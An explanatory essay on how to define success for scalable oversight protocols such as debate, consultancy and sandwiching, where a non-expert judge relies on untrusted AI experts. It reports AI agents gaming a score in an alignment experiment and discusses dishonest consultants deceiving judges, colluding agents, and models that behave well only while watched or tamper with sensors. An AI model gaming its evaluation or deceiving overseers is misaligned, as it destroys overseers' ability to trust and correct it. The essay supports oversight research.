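# Defining success for a non-expert who relies on untrusted experts

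## The delegation problem and the four parts of a success criterion

People regularly act on advice that they cannot check. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) who knows more and has interests of its own. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, call much the same problem scalable oversight, meaning how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. Work on either problem leads to a set of rules for getting advice from someone the recipient has no particular reason to trust. Anyone who designs such rules, or decides whether to rely on them, needs a success criterion, which is a statement of what the rules must achieve.

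*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, introduces the problem with a patient who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. A good answer depends on facts, such as the cost and the risk of complications, and on how the patient weighs them. Doctors know some of the facts, people who have had the operation know others, and machines may eventually handle such questions better than any human. Ought makes the problem hard by assuming that the experts care only about the score the patient gives their answers. That score might be a payment for a human expert or the reward signal in training for an AI system.

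Suppose one expert advises against surgery because the risks outweigh the benefits, and another recommends it because it will pay for itself over ten years. The patient has to decide which expert deserves the higher score. Waiting for the outcome may take years, and even then the result can be hard to interpret. The patient also can't work through the experts' full reasoning, because it depends on knowledge and capacity that the patient lacks and consulted them for. Ought contrasts this with closed tasks such as the board game Go, where anyone can count the territory and see who won.

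In its written notes, Ought asks how to structure incentives so that untrusted experts are "as helpful as experts intrinsically motivated to help you". In the talk, Stuhlmüller asked for a mechanism under which the experts *try* to be that helpful, but he later commented that he probably endorses the notes more than what he said. The difference matters because an expert can try hard and still fail to get a true answer across to someone who cannot follow it. Under the written version, success depends on the help the non-expert actually receives.

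Ought's own proposal, factored evaluation, breaks a hard question into easier ones. The patient cannot say which expert is right about surgery, but can read ten Reddit posts, say which of two summaries reflects them better, and use judgments like that to work up to the harder question. Ought tried this on people who had to decide, without reading the Wikipedia article, whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. Ought instructed one expert to answer honestly and the other to trick the reader. When an audience member asked about incentives, Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the honest expert was not yet rewarded for honesty and that Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. The experiment could therefore test whether a non-expert can pick out an honest answer, but not whether a score alone would lead an expert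 to give one.

### The parties and the rules

The patient in Ought's example is the *judge*, the non-expert who must decide with limited time and knowledge. A judge may be a person or an AI model weaker than the experts. Researchers often use the model as a cheap substitute for the person, but the two do not always behave alike. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges read arguments between two AI models about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before reading to 57.6% after. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant by conventional standards.

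An *untrusted expert* is an adviser who knows more than the judge and acts to raise its own score, whether or not that means telling the truth. It will give true answers if they earn the best scores. This assumption is deliberately minimal, and Stuhlmüller expected that designers would eventually have to assume more about their experts. Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, a related scheme from Paul Christiano's writings on AI control, instead assumes ten agents, of whom one or two probably want to help and the rest may be malicious. Any agent may challenge another's proposal, and the person in charge settles the argument. Christiano thought the scheme might extend to agents who care only about collecting points, but he warned that collusion then becomes a significant concern, since two such agents may do better by cooperating than by exposing each other.

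The *protocol* is the set of rules for who says what, what the judge may check, and how the experts are scored. It can be used in training, where the judge's verdicts teach an AI system which answers to give. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines a scalable oversight protocol in this sense, as one that uses a weaker judge's supervision to produce a training signal for a highly capable AI. A protocol can also be used when someone must accept or reject a given answer.

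The comparison case is the *truthful expert*, meaning the same expert, with the same knowledge and resources, trying to give the right answer. It corresponds to Ought's intrinsically motivated helper, with the simplifying assumption that the questions have right answers. Ought also began its experiments with such questions, and planned to move on to more subjective ones. A truthful expert can still be wrong. For example, perhaps no doctor knows how a given patient's eyes will heal, and no scoring rule can extract knowledge that the expert does not have. Holding knowledge and resources fixed separates errors caused by the expert's ignorance from those caused by its motives or by the judge's difficulty understanding the expert.

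### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate. Two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins and which loses. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the agents chose to contest, not every consideration that bears on the choice. Whether the truthful agent tends to win depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat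 whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, training should favour honest answers, and the trained system can then state its answer without a debate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The experimenters choose the consultant's side at random, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs, which can teach a model merely to sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true from false. No opponent points out omissions, so the judge has to draw out the evidence alone. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended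 in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, although an ordinary model does not argue for the wrong side half the time.

Consultancy and debate both have versions in which the experts choose their own side. In open consultancy, the consultant picks which answer to defend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it. They argue that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison.

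### What "the protocol works" leaves unsaid

Michael and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories that the experts could read and the judges could not. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. To say whether debate worked, we first have to decide four things: what to compare the protocol with, how to measure the result, which questions the protocol has to handle, and how many resources it may use.

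Whether debate counts as a success can depend on what it is compared with. It scored ten points higher than consultancy, but 8.5 points below the roughly 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated was the best anyone could do on those questions, some of which were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy on all tasks. On tasks where the experts had an article that the judge lacked, debate also beat the judge's unaided guess, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. On the remaining tasks, it had little or no advantage over a judge who answered alone. The human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues reached 57.6%, which is 16 points above where they started and about 8 points above a coin toss. Answering Ought's question requires comparing the judge with the truthful expert. The accuracy gap is the truthful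 expert's accuracy minus the judge's accuracy under the protocol.

Even when the comparison is settled, the choice of measure can make the same result look large or small. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% with a critic arguing against each solution. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore added about two percentage points, or about 45% of the improvement gained by training on the correct answers. Both descriptions are correct, and the paper reports both.

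Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. Elasky and colleagues avoided it when comparing debate with consultancy because a judge who gives the same verdict nearly every time can score well if that verdict is usually correct. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert picks any answer and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models, this judge would score very well without providing any oversight. Finally, accuracy counts every decision equally, while a person with a few large decisions and many small ones may care more about regret, the total value lost across all decisions compared with following the truthful expert.

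Theory and experiment differ most in the range of questions they cover. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a suitable efficient judge with whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is a very large class, containing all problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the question. The definition of a valid debate in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires that the honest side have a way to win on every input, whatever the dishonest side does. This is a worst-case guarantee, whereas an experiment yields an average over selected questions, which in the study by Michael and colleagues were hard reading-comprehension questions about short fiction. The 84% figure would fall far short of the theorem's standard. But the theorem assumes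 ideal players and replaces the human judge with an algorithm, so it gives no accuracy figure for any actual judge.

A success criterion that ignores cost can be trivial to meet. Michael and colleagues pointed out that if debates could go on indefinitely, the debaters could quote the entire story, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. They therefore deducted 0.05 from the judge's score for each extra round. The score also penalised confident mistakes. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, even though 74% of the sessions ended in the right answer. They would have done better to report even odds at the outset and stop, which would have scored −1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure cost as the number of bits the judge must inspect, and note that earlier theory established what debate can solve but did not analyse the cost of human oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*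 (2026) combines range and cost in a single aim, to solve broad classes of problems with few queries to human judgment. Irving and colleagues are concerned with competitiveness, because a safe method that costs too much or gives up too much performance will lose out to simply trusting the expert.

### An invented example

A made-up case can show how these choices interact. A judge faces 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and can make them alone, follow a truthful expert, or use a protocol with untrusted experts. A decision's worth is what the judge loses by getting it wrong. Ten decisions are worth a great deal, and the other 990 are worth almost nothing.

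| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | right on 60% of decisions |
| Truthful expert | right on 90% |
| Judge under the protocol | right on 84% |
| Large decisions | 10, worth 1,000 units each |
| Small decisions | 990, worth 1 unit each |
| Judge's time when asking a trusted expert | 2 minutes per decision |
| Judge's time under the protocol | 10 minutes per decision |

The 84% here is an assumption, unrelated to the 84% that Michael and colleagues measured. All three accuracy figures are averages over the full 1,000 decisions, so they do not determine which decisions are wrong. The judge's errors under the protocol could include all ten large decisions or none of them.

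## Choosing the comparison and matching a truthful expert

For someone who wants advice as good as a truthful expert's, the simplest criterion is that the judge should be right about as often as that expert would be. To apply it, a designer needs a set of questions with known answers and a tolerance, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest shortfall the designer will accept. The protocol succeeds if

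accuracy under the protocol ≥ truthful expert's accuracy − ε

The judge's accuracy can fall below the truthful expert's by at most ε. In the invented example, the truthful expert is right on 90% of decisions and the judge on 84%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. The protocol passes if ε is 10 points and fails if ε is 5. The criterion does not set ε, so the designer has to choose it, for example by deciding how many extra errors are acceptable. A tolerance of 10 points allows up to 100 more errors in 1,000 decisions than the truthful expert would make. The criterion sets no upper limit on the judge's accuracy, since a judge may do better than the expert by adding something the expert did not know.

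### The share of the gap recovered

The accuracy gap doesn't show how much the protocol helped. A judge who would have been right 83% of the time alone gains almost nothing from a protocol that reaches 84%. Researchers therefore often report how much of the distance between the unaided judge and the expert the protocol covers:

share recovered = (protocol − judge alone) / (truthful expert − judge alone)

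In the invented example, this share is (84 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 80%. A share of 0% means the judge did no better than when working alone, and 100% means the judge did as well as the truthful expert.

The measure comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong AI model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues defined it in 2023 and called it "performance gap recovered", according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). The weak model corresponds to the unaided judge, and the strong ceiling, a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers, corresponds to the truthful expert. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a check for people who have a few correct answers. If training the strong model directly on those answers produces fewer errors than training it on the weak model's labels, they have no reason to use the labels, however much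 of the gap the labels recover.

When the two baselines are close together, small changes in accuracy produce large changes in the share. On one mathematics test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the strong ceiling was 19.6%, a difference of 8.2 points. Each point of accuracy therefore adds about 12 points to the share. Versions of the paper's method scored between 12.0% and 21.8%, so their shares ranged from 7% to 127%.

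Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose a judge alone is right 86% of the time, a truthful expert is right 90% of the time, and the judge using the protocol is right on 88% of 500 test questions. The share recovered is 50%. But the 95% margin of error on that 88% is about 2.8 points either way, so the share could be anywhere from about −20% to 120%, which means the protocol could be useless or could fully match the expert. With the invented example's baselines of 60% and 90%, a score of 84% on 500 questions would put the share between about 69% and 91%.

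Both ranges treat the baselines as exact. If the 86% and 90% also came from separate tests of 500 questions, their 4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the share's true denominator could be close to zero. The accuracy gap has no denominator, so it avoids this problem. If the expert's 90% is exact, the same test gives an estimated shortfall of 2 points and makes a shortfall above 5 points unlikely, which is enough to apply the criterion with ε at 5. Reporting all three accuracies and the number of questions is safer than reporting the share alone.

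A high share may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which two researchers at the AI company spent seven days trying to raise the share for a pair of small models and reached 23%. Copies of its model Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97%. But Anthropic found that the agents gamed the score in ways its researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then disappeared in production.

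### Whom to compare the judge with

The judge's unaided accuracy is the easiest comparison to measure, because it requires no expert. A protocol that does not beat it offers no gain in accuracy to justify its use. But it is a low standard, since in the invented example a protocol that raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 61% would beat it and still leave the judge 29 percentage points below the truthful expert.

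Ought's question requires a comparison with a truthful expert, but nobody can observe this expert directly. The designer must estimate how well an expert who aims for a high score would do if they aimed to be correct instead. Experimenters can instruct a human expert to be honest, as Ought did. With an AI model, they can train a copy on correct answers and use its performance, called the strong ceiling, as the estimate. Training may give the copy new knowledge as well as draw out what the original already had, so the ceiling can overstate how well a truthful version of the original would do.

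A designer with several advisers can use the best of them as the comparison. In the mixed-crowd scheme described on Arbital, Christiano has ten agents, which are programs of roughly human ability. Each starts with a budget of points and runs slowly unless it spends points on more computing power. Any agent may propose an action, claim that Christiano would approve of it, and estimate what he would pay for the time spent thinking it up. Any other agent may challenge the action or the estimate. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer earns points. If one succeeds, the action is blocked and the proposer loses points to the challenger.

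Christiano can't listen to every argument in full, since they may be frequent, complicated and conducted by very smart agents. He suggests that the agents bet points on what he would believe after hearing them out, so that he can save his attention for claims they seriously disagree about. He guesses that the scheme works if and only if the arguments do. In that case, malicious agents who interfere with helpful ones will tend to lose points to them.

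The aim is to make a group with some helpful members behave helpfully as a whole. This is a demanding standard. If one agent is helpful and right 90% of the time, but the other nine always agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote is always wrong. Comparing the group with its helpful member is also practical because that agent exists, so the designer need not imagine how a self-interested agent would behave if it were truthful. But Christiano allows that perhaps none of the agents reliably wants to help in every context, in which case matching the best of them would achieve much less.

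Christiano proposed a broader comparison in his 2014 essay *The Steering Problem*. He asks whether people with access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as Hugh, a well-motivated human with the same abilities. The program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if anyone whose project relies on Hugh could use the program instead without making the project much more expensive, where expense includes time, computation, human labour and side effects. In the invented example, the judge spends ten minutes per decision under the protocol and two with a trusted expert, so the protocol might fail this test even if it fully closed the accuracy gap.

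Christiano's definition can cover work that has no answer key. His example is an AI that runs an academic conference. Evaluating the conference thoroughly would make it much more expensive, and evaluating it superficially would reward whatever looks good, but an organiser who cares about the conference needs neither evaluation. However, the definition covers every project that could use Hugh, and a tester can try only a few of them.

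The essay also gives a stricter version of the accuracy criterion for yes-or-no questions. A system answers questions at Hugh's level if its judgments are never *predictably* worse than his. A protocol could match a truthful expert's 90% accuracy on average and still fail this test if someone could predict that it would do worse than the expert on, for example, the ten large decisions.

### Sandwiching

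Each of these comparisons except the judge alone requires a reference score. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed getting it from people who know more than the AI model. In this approach, which Cotra called sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group provides the standard.

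Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a lot of medical text that tended to answer like a random internet user. She asked whether people without medical training could get advice from it that doctors would approve of. In the comments, she agreed that the experts should take no part in training. If they helped, the experiment would no longer resemble a future in which no human expert is available.

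*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then compare the result with the same model trained under their own careful supervision. This comes close to the comparison with a truthful expert, because the model's knowledge stays nearly the same and only the supervision changes.

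Their first experiment was simpler. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words. On QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer. The results for people, with or without the model, come from four participants on each task and 100 questions per condition, while the model alone answered the full question sets. The last three rows of the table are derived from the rows above them.

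| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 14.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Share recovered, starting from person alone | 55% | 63% |
| Share recovered, starting from model alone | 40% | 37% |

People who used the model did much better than either people or the model alone, but remained well short of the expert estimates. The choice of starting point matters a good deal. On the reading questions, the share falls from 63% to 37% if the alternative to the protocol is accepting the model's answer. Combining the four participants' answers in a weighted vote, both with and without the model, raises the share to 83%.

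The reference scores are less reliable than they look. The 90% for exam questions is the MMLU paper's assumption about what a committee of experts would score. The 93.5% is for a team of readers with no time limit, so the gap on that task reflects lack of time as well as the limits of the method. Neither number measures how well this model could have done if it had reported everything it knew.

The person-alone baseline also depends on who takes part. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task for doing far better without the model than the others did (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading questions). Including them would have raised the baselines to about 63% and 57%. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude these two, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that doing so makes it harder to see cases where the model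 does not help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if no one knew the answer. The model was an ordinary assistant trained to be helpful. It made confident mistakes but had no incentive to defend wrong answers, so the experiment did not test how a judge would cope with an untrusted expert.

These doubts persist in later work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefits depended heavily on the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The evidence that such protocols work therefore still comes mainly from experiments.

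*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to a task with no single correct answer. A non-expert who wants a website can give only a short description of it, and the AI has to write a full requirements document that matches what the person wants. The method divides the job into a tree of small topics and asks the person to choose or rank options on each one. The person can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system keeps the answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them.

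To score the result, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what the person wanted, so they had language models write a detailed requirements document for each of 37 real websites and treated that document as the person's hidden intention. The score is the fraction of its individual requirements that the new document satisfies. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the documents, the score rose 19.5 percentage points, from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the new method. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a 54% improvement, which is relative to the score after ordinary conversation.

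Even that gain depends on a weak comparison, because ordinary conversation did worse than Gemini's coding tool, which scored 0.464 with no conversation at all. The new method beat that tool by 9 points. It beat the corresponding tools by only 2 points with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.618 against 0.597) and by 19 points with OpenAI's GPT-5. The method did best in all three cases, but none of these comparisons is with a document that an expert helped to produce, so they don't support the paper's claim that non-experts can produce "expert-level" documents.

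AI models also played most of the human parts. One model simulated the non-expert, and another judged the documents against requirements that a model had written. When Zhou and colleagues checked these substitutes, human annotators rejected only 0.5% of the requirements as unreasonable, and three AI judges agreed with one another on 87% to 90% of a sample. But agreement between AI judges does not show that human experts would agree with them. The study of real users had one participant, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases. Scores rose as that person answered more questions, which is encouraging but little evidence of how other people would do.

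### When the reference is wrong, disputed or missing

A truthful expert may be mistaken, so the accuracy criterion can approve a protocol that makes the judge less accurate. Suppose the judge alone is right 60% of the time, the truthful expert 55%, and the judge under the protocol 56%. The protocol passes even with ε at zero. The share recovered is (56 − 60) / (55 − 60), or 80%, the same as in the invented example where the protocol helped. A sensible criterion therefore also requires the judge to be more accurate with the protocol than alone.

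A mistake in the reference itself is worse. If doctors supply the reference answers and are wrong, an AI that could give the right answer scores highest by repeating their error. Christiano's *The state of the steering problem* raises a similar concern about systems that take their goals from a person's behaviour without examining the reasons for it. Such a system might detect that the person is making a mistake and not correct for it. Christiano did not know how to build an algorithm that could identify a person's statement as an error, even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time to think. Having several experts check each answer makes errors in the reference less likely, but cannot rule out mistakes that all the experts share.

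Other questions have no agreed right answer, so accuracy is undefined. The decision about laser eye surgery is partly like this, because a designer can apply the criterion to the rate of complications but not to how much a patient should mind wearing glasses. A designer could instead compare the protocol's advice with what the patient would decide after learning everything the expert knows. A commenter on Cotra's post described a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, so the right comparison is the contract that an owner with legal training would write. The commenter doubted that anyone has a good solution, even though people have faced the problem for centuries.

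People may read the same written statement of what someone wants differently. When Zhou and colleagues gave human annotators the same requirements document and the same unfinished conversation, the annotators chose the same next answer only 72% of the time. Requiring a protocol to agree with one annotator 90% of the time would make little sense. On such questions, ε has to allow for how much honest, informed people disagree. Another commenter on Cotra's post thought that sandwiching on medical advice would miss the hardest disagreements, because people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice but agree much less on what is good in general.

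The most difficult case is an expert who knows more than every human who could supply the reference. The criterion still makes sense, because a truthful version of the expert would have some level of accuracy, but nobody can measure that level by asking a better-informed person. In *The Steering Problem*, Christiano drops the comparison with Hugh for systems beyond human level. He asks instead for a system that works towards its owner's interests and is nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system that the same abilities could produce. That aim is reasonable, but it also leaves a tester without a reference score.

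A non-expert can still make partial checks. In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* by johnswentworth (2023), Jonathan Paulson argued that checking work is often easier than doing it. Another commenter pointed out that Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon. An outcome this plain can serve as the reference. johnswentworth replied that when clients successfully rely on experts, it is usually because the work is fairly standard and other experts can notice when someone does it badly. A placebo may fool a patient when it would not fool another doctor. That safeguard fails when no human has enough expertise to notice bad work. Cotra likewise expected outcomes to become unreliable evidence once AI systems could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to observe those outcomes.

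Specialists who cannot answer a question may still rule out some answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such "complementary labels" to estimate an AI's accuracy on tasks beyond any single expert. Suppose each question has four options, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong options at random. When the AI is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the option they ruled out. If it picks ruled-out options on 5% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 15%. The calculation fails if the specialists mostly rule out obviously bad options that the AI would never choose, and it can't be done for questions on which no specialist can rule anything out.

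Cotra's answer was to extrapolate. If the same techniques let non-experts match experts in many fields, and worked for people at many levels of ability, she saw no particular reason they would stop working once the model became slightly better than the best humans. This is plausible if the model is only slightly better and behaves as earlier models did. The extrapolation is much weaker if the model behaves well only while people can check its work, and Cotra accepted that her proposed projects were not designed to detect such a model.

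## Testing whether the protocol rewards truth

A judge may be as accurate as a truthful expert because the protocol scored the expert higher for true answers than it would have for false ones. Or the expert may have been honest regardless of the score, in which case the judge may do badly once the expert learns that false answers score higher. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so anyone who expects to deal with untrusted experts has to check which answers the protocol rewards.

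Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the point with OpenTrust, the protocol in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, choose a side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would have been right equally often. If the expert was answering as well as it could, the accuracy gap would be zero, and the protocol would pass the accuracy criterion even with ε at zero, although the expert would have received full reward for any answer.

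### The agent score difference

To measure the incentive directly, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues run a protocol twice on each question. The expert argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. The judge ends each run by giving a probability to the answer that the expert defended, and the expert's score is the logarithm of that probability. The agent score difference is what the expert gains by arguing for the truth:

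agent score difference = log p(true answer, when argued for) − log p(false answer, when argued for)

In their example, the judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying expert with probability 0.6. These need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. The difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means that the protocol rewards truth more than lying. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

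The same example shows that accuracy can change widely while the incentive stays the same. Both probabilities are above one half, so this judge always sides with the expert. The judge is therefore right 95% of the time if the expert argues for the truth on 95% of questions, but only 50% of the time if the experimenters choose the expert's side by tossing a coin. The agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how often the expert argues for the truth.

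The effect of a difference of 0.29 on an expert's behaviour depends on how strictly the expert follows its score. The paper represents this strictness with a parameter β. An expert with β at 1 would argue for the truth 57% of the time, and one with β close to zero would always do so.

The measure adds no information beyond the judge's own score when two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers at the same time. The judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as "the expert", so a judge who gives the true answer probability p must give the false one 1 − p. The difference is then log(p / (1 − p)), which increases with p. At p = 0.8 it is 1.39. In consultancy there is no opponent, and what the judge reads depends on which side the consultant takes. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on how often the consultant is honest, as in the coin-toss example.

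A protocol can have a good average difference and still reward lying on some questions. If the difference is +0.5 on 90 questions and −2 on ten, the average is +0.25, but an expert who can tell which questions are which will lie on the ten. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst differences, but they leave that to future work.

Rewarding the truth also doesn't guarantee that the judge learns it. Suppose the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 0.4 when the expert argues for it, and the false answer 0.3 when the expert argues for that one. The difference is again 0.29, so the expert does better by telling the truth, but the judge still doesn't believe it. This may not matter to someone who uses the scores to train an expert and then relies on the expert's answers, but the protocol fails for someone who has to act on the judge's verdict.

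### A first comparison of protocols

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The five expert configurations were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 without one.

They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors, because a logarithmic score becomes infinite when the judge assigns an answer zero probability. In the form printed in the paper, the difference becomes twice the gap between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2. The judge in the 0.8 and 0.6 example would score 0.4.

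| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, expert paid for agreeing | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than the unaided judge. The unaided judge's score of 1.24 corresponds to giving the right answer an average probability of 81%, and debate raised that to between 84% and 86%. Consultancy did much worse than the unaided judge. Letting the judge question a single expert seems to have given the expert more chances to mislead. The number of turns made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were easy.

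Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, and it is too small to support more than that. They also found that the reward for truth was larger for debaters who were better at persuading the judge. This trend appeared in all four versions of debate but not consistently in consultancy. Each trend is based on five expert configurations.

The more serious limitation is that the dishonesty was acted, because the researchers told a model which answer to defend. The model argued as well as it could, but it had no practice at fooling this judge. The researchers acknowledge that the results matter only if current models can imitate a dishonest expert reasonably well. The method also requires them to know the true answer to assign the sides.

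### The early experiments and the random consultant

Most experiments on debate have compared judges' accuracy under debate with their accuracy under consultancy. The study by Michael and colleagues, which drew on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, found that judges were 84% accurate under debate and 74% accurate under consultancy. Most of the experts came from New York University's debate team. Judges did well when a consultant argued for the right answer, but dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time.

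With GPT-4 as the expert, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They did better when the AI consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%), apparently because GPT-4's lies were easy to spot. A protocol can therefore score well because the dishonest expert is bad at lying.

The human experts had a reason to win, because Michael and colleagues ranked them by how much probability the judges gave to their side. But the researchers accept that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy. Ruling this out would require putting much more pressure on the debaters.

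In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human experts with language models that could read a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues report that selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy. *Confirmation bias* reports the opposite effect for consultancy in the same study, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants but were right less often. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks and also found that debate outperformed consultancy.

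In all three studies, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes when summarising them, debate beat consultancy when the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this baseline is too weak. Beating it shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time, which is useful to know but unsurprising. No one would deploy an adviser that lies half the time, so the result doesn't show that debate improves on the adviser people would otherwise use.

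Michael and colleagues reply that they deliberately use the coin toss to represent the worst that training on human ratings could produce. They concede that a model trained this way may well be right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* adds the statistical reason that an even split gives researchers as much data on a wrong expert as on a right one.

The arithmetic also favours random assignment more than the objection allows. When the sides are split evenly, accuracy depends directly on how much more often the judge sides with a truthful expert than with a lying one:

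accuracy = 50% + half of that difference

At 74% accuracy, the truth won 48 percentage points more often than the lie, and at 84% it won 68 points more often. A judge who believed everyone would score exactly 50%. Random consultancy therefore reveals the problem with OpenTrust, but letting the expert choose its side hides it whenever the expert is mostly honest.

Testing whether debate is worth using in place of an ordinary model's advice requires open consultancy rather than random consultancy. *Confirmation bias* notes that Fabien Roger, who introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024, argued that researchers should also train the consultant to convince the judge, because only then is it a strong baseline. The paper observes that even untrained open consultancy has been hard to beat reliably.

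### Weak judges rewarding stronger models

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline. The judge had to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a problem was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the experts had no text hidden from the judge. In consultancy, the model that wrote the solution defended it. In debate, a critic also chose whether to agree or disagree.

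In place of accuracy they used macro-F1, which rates the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two results.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
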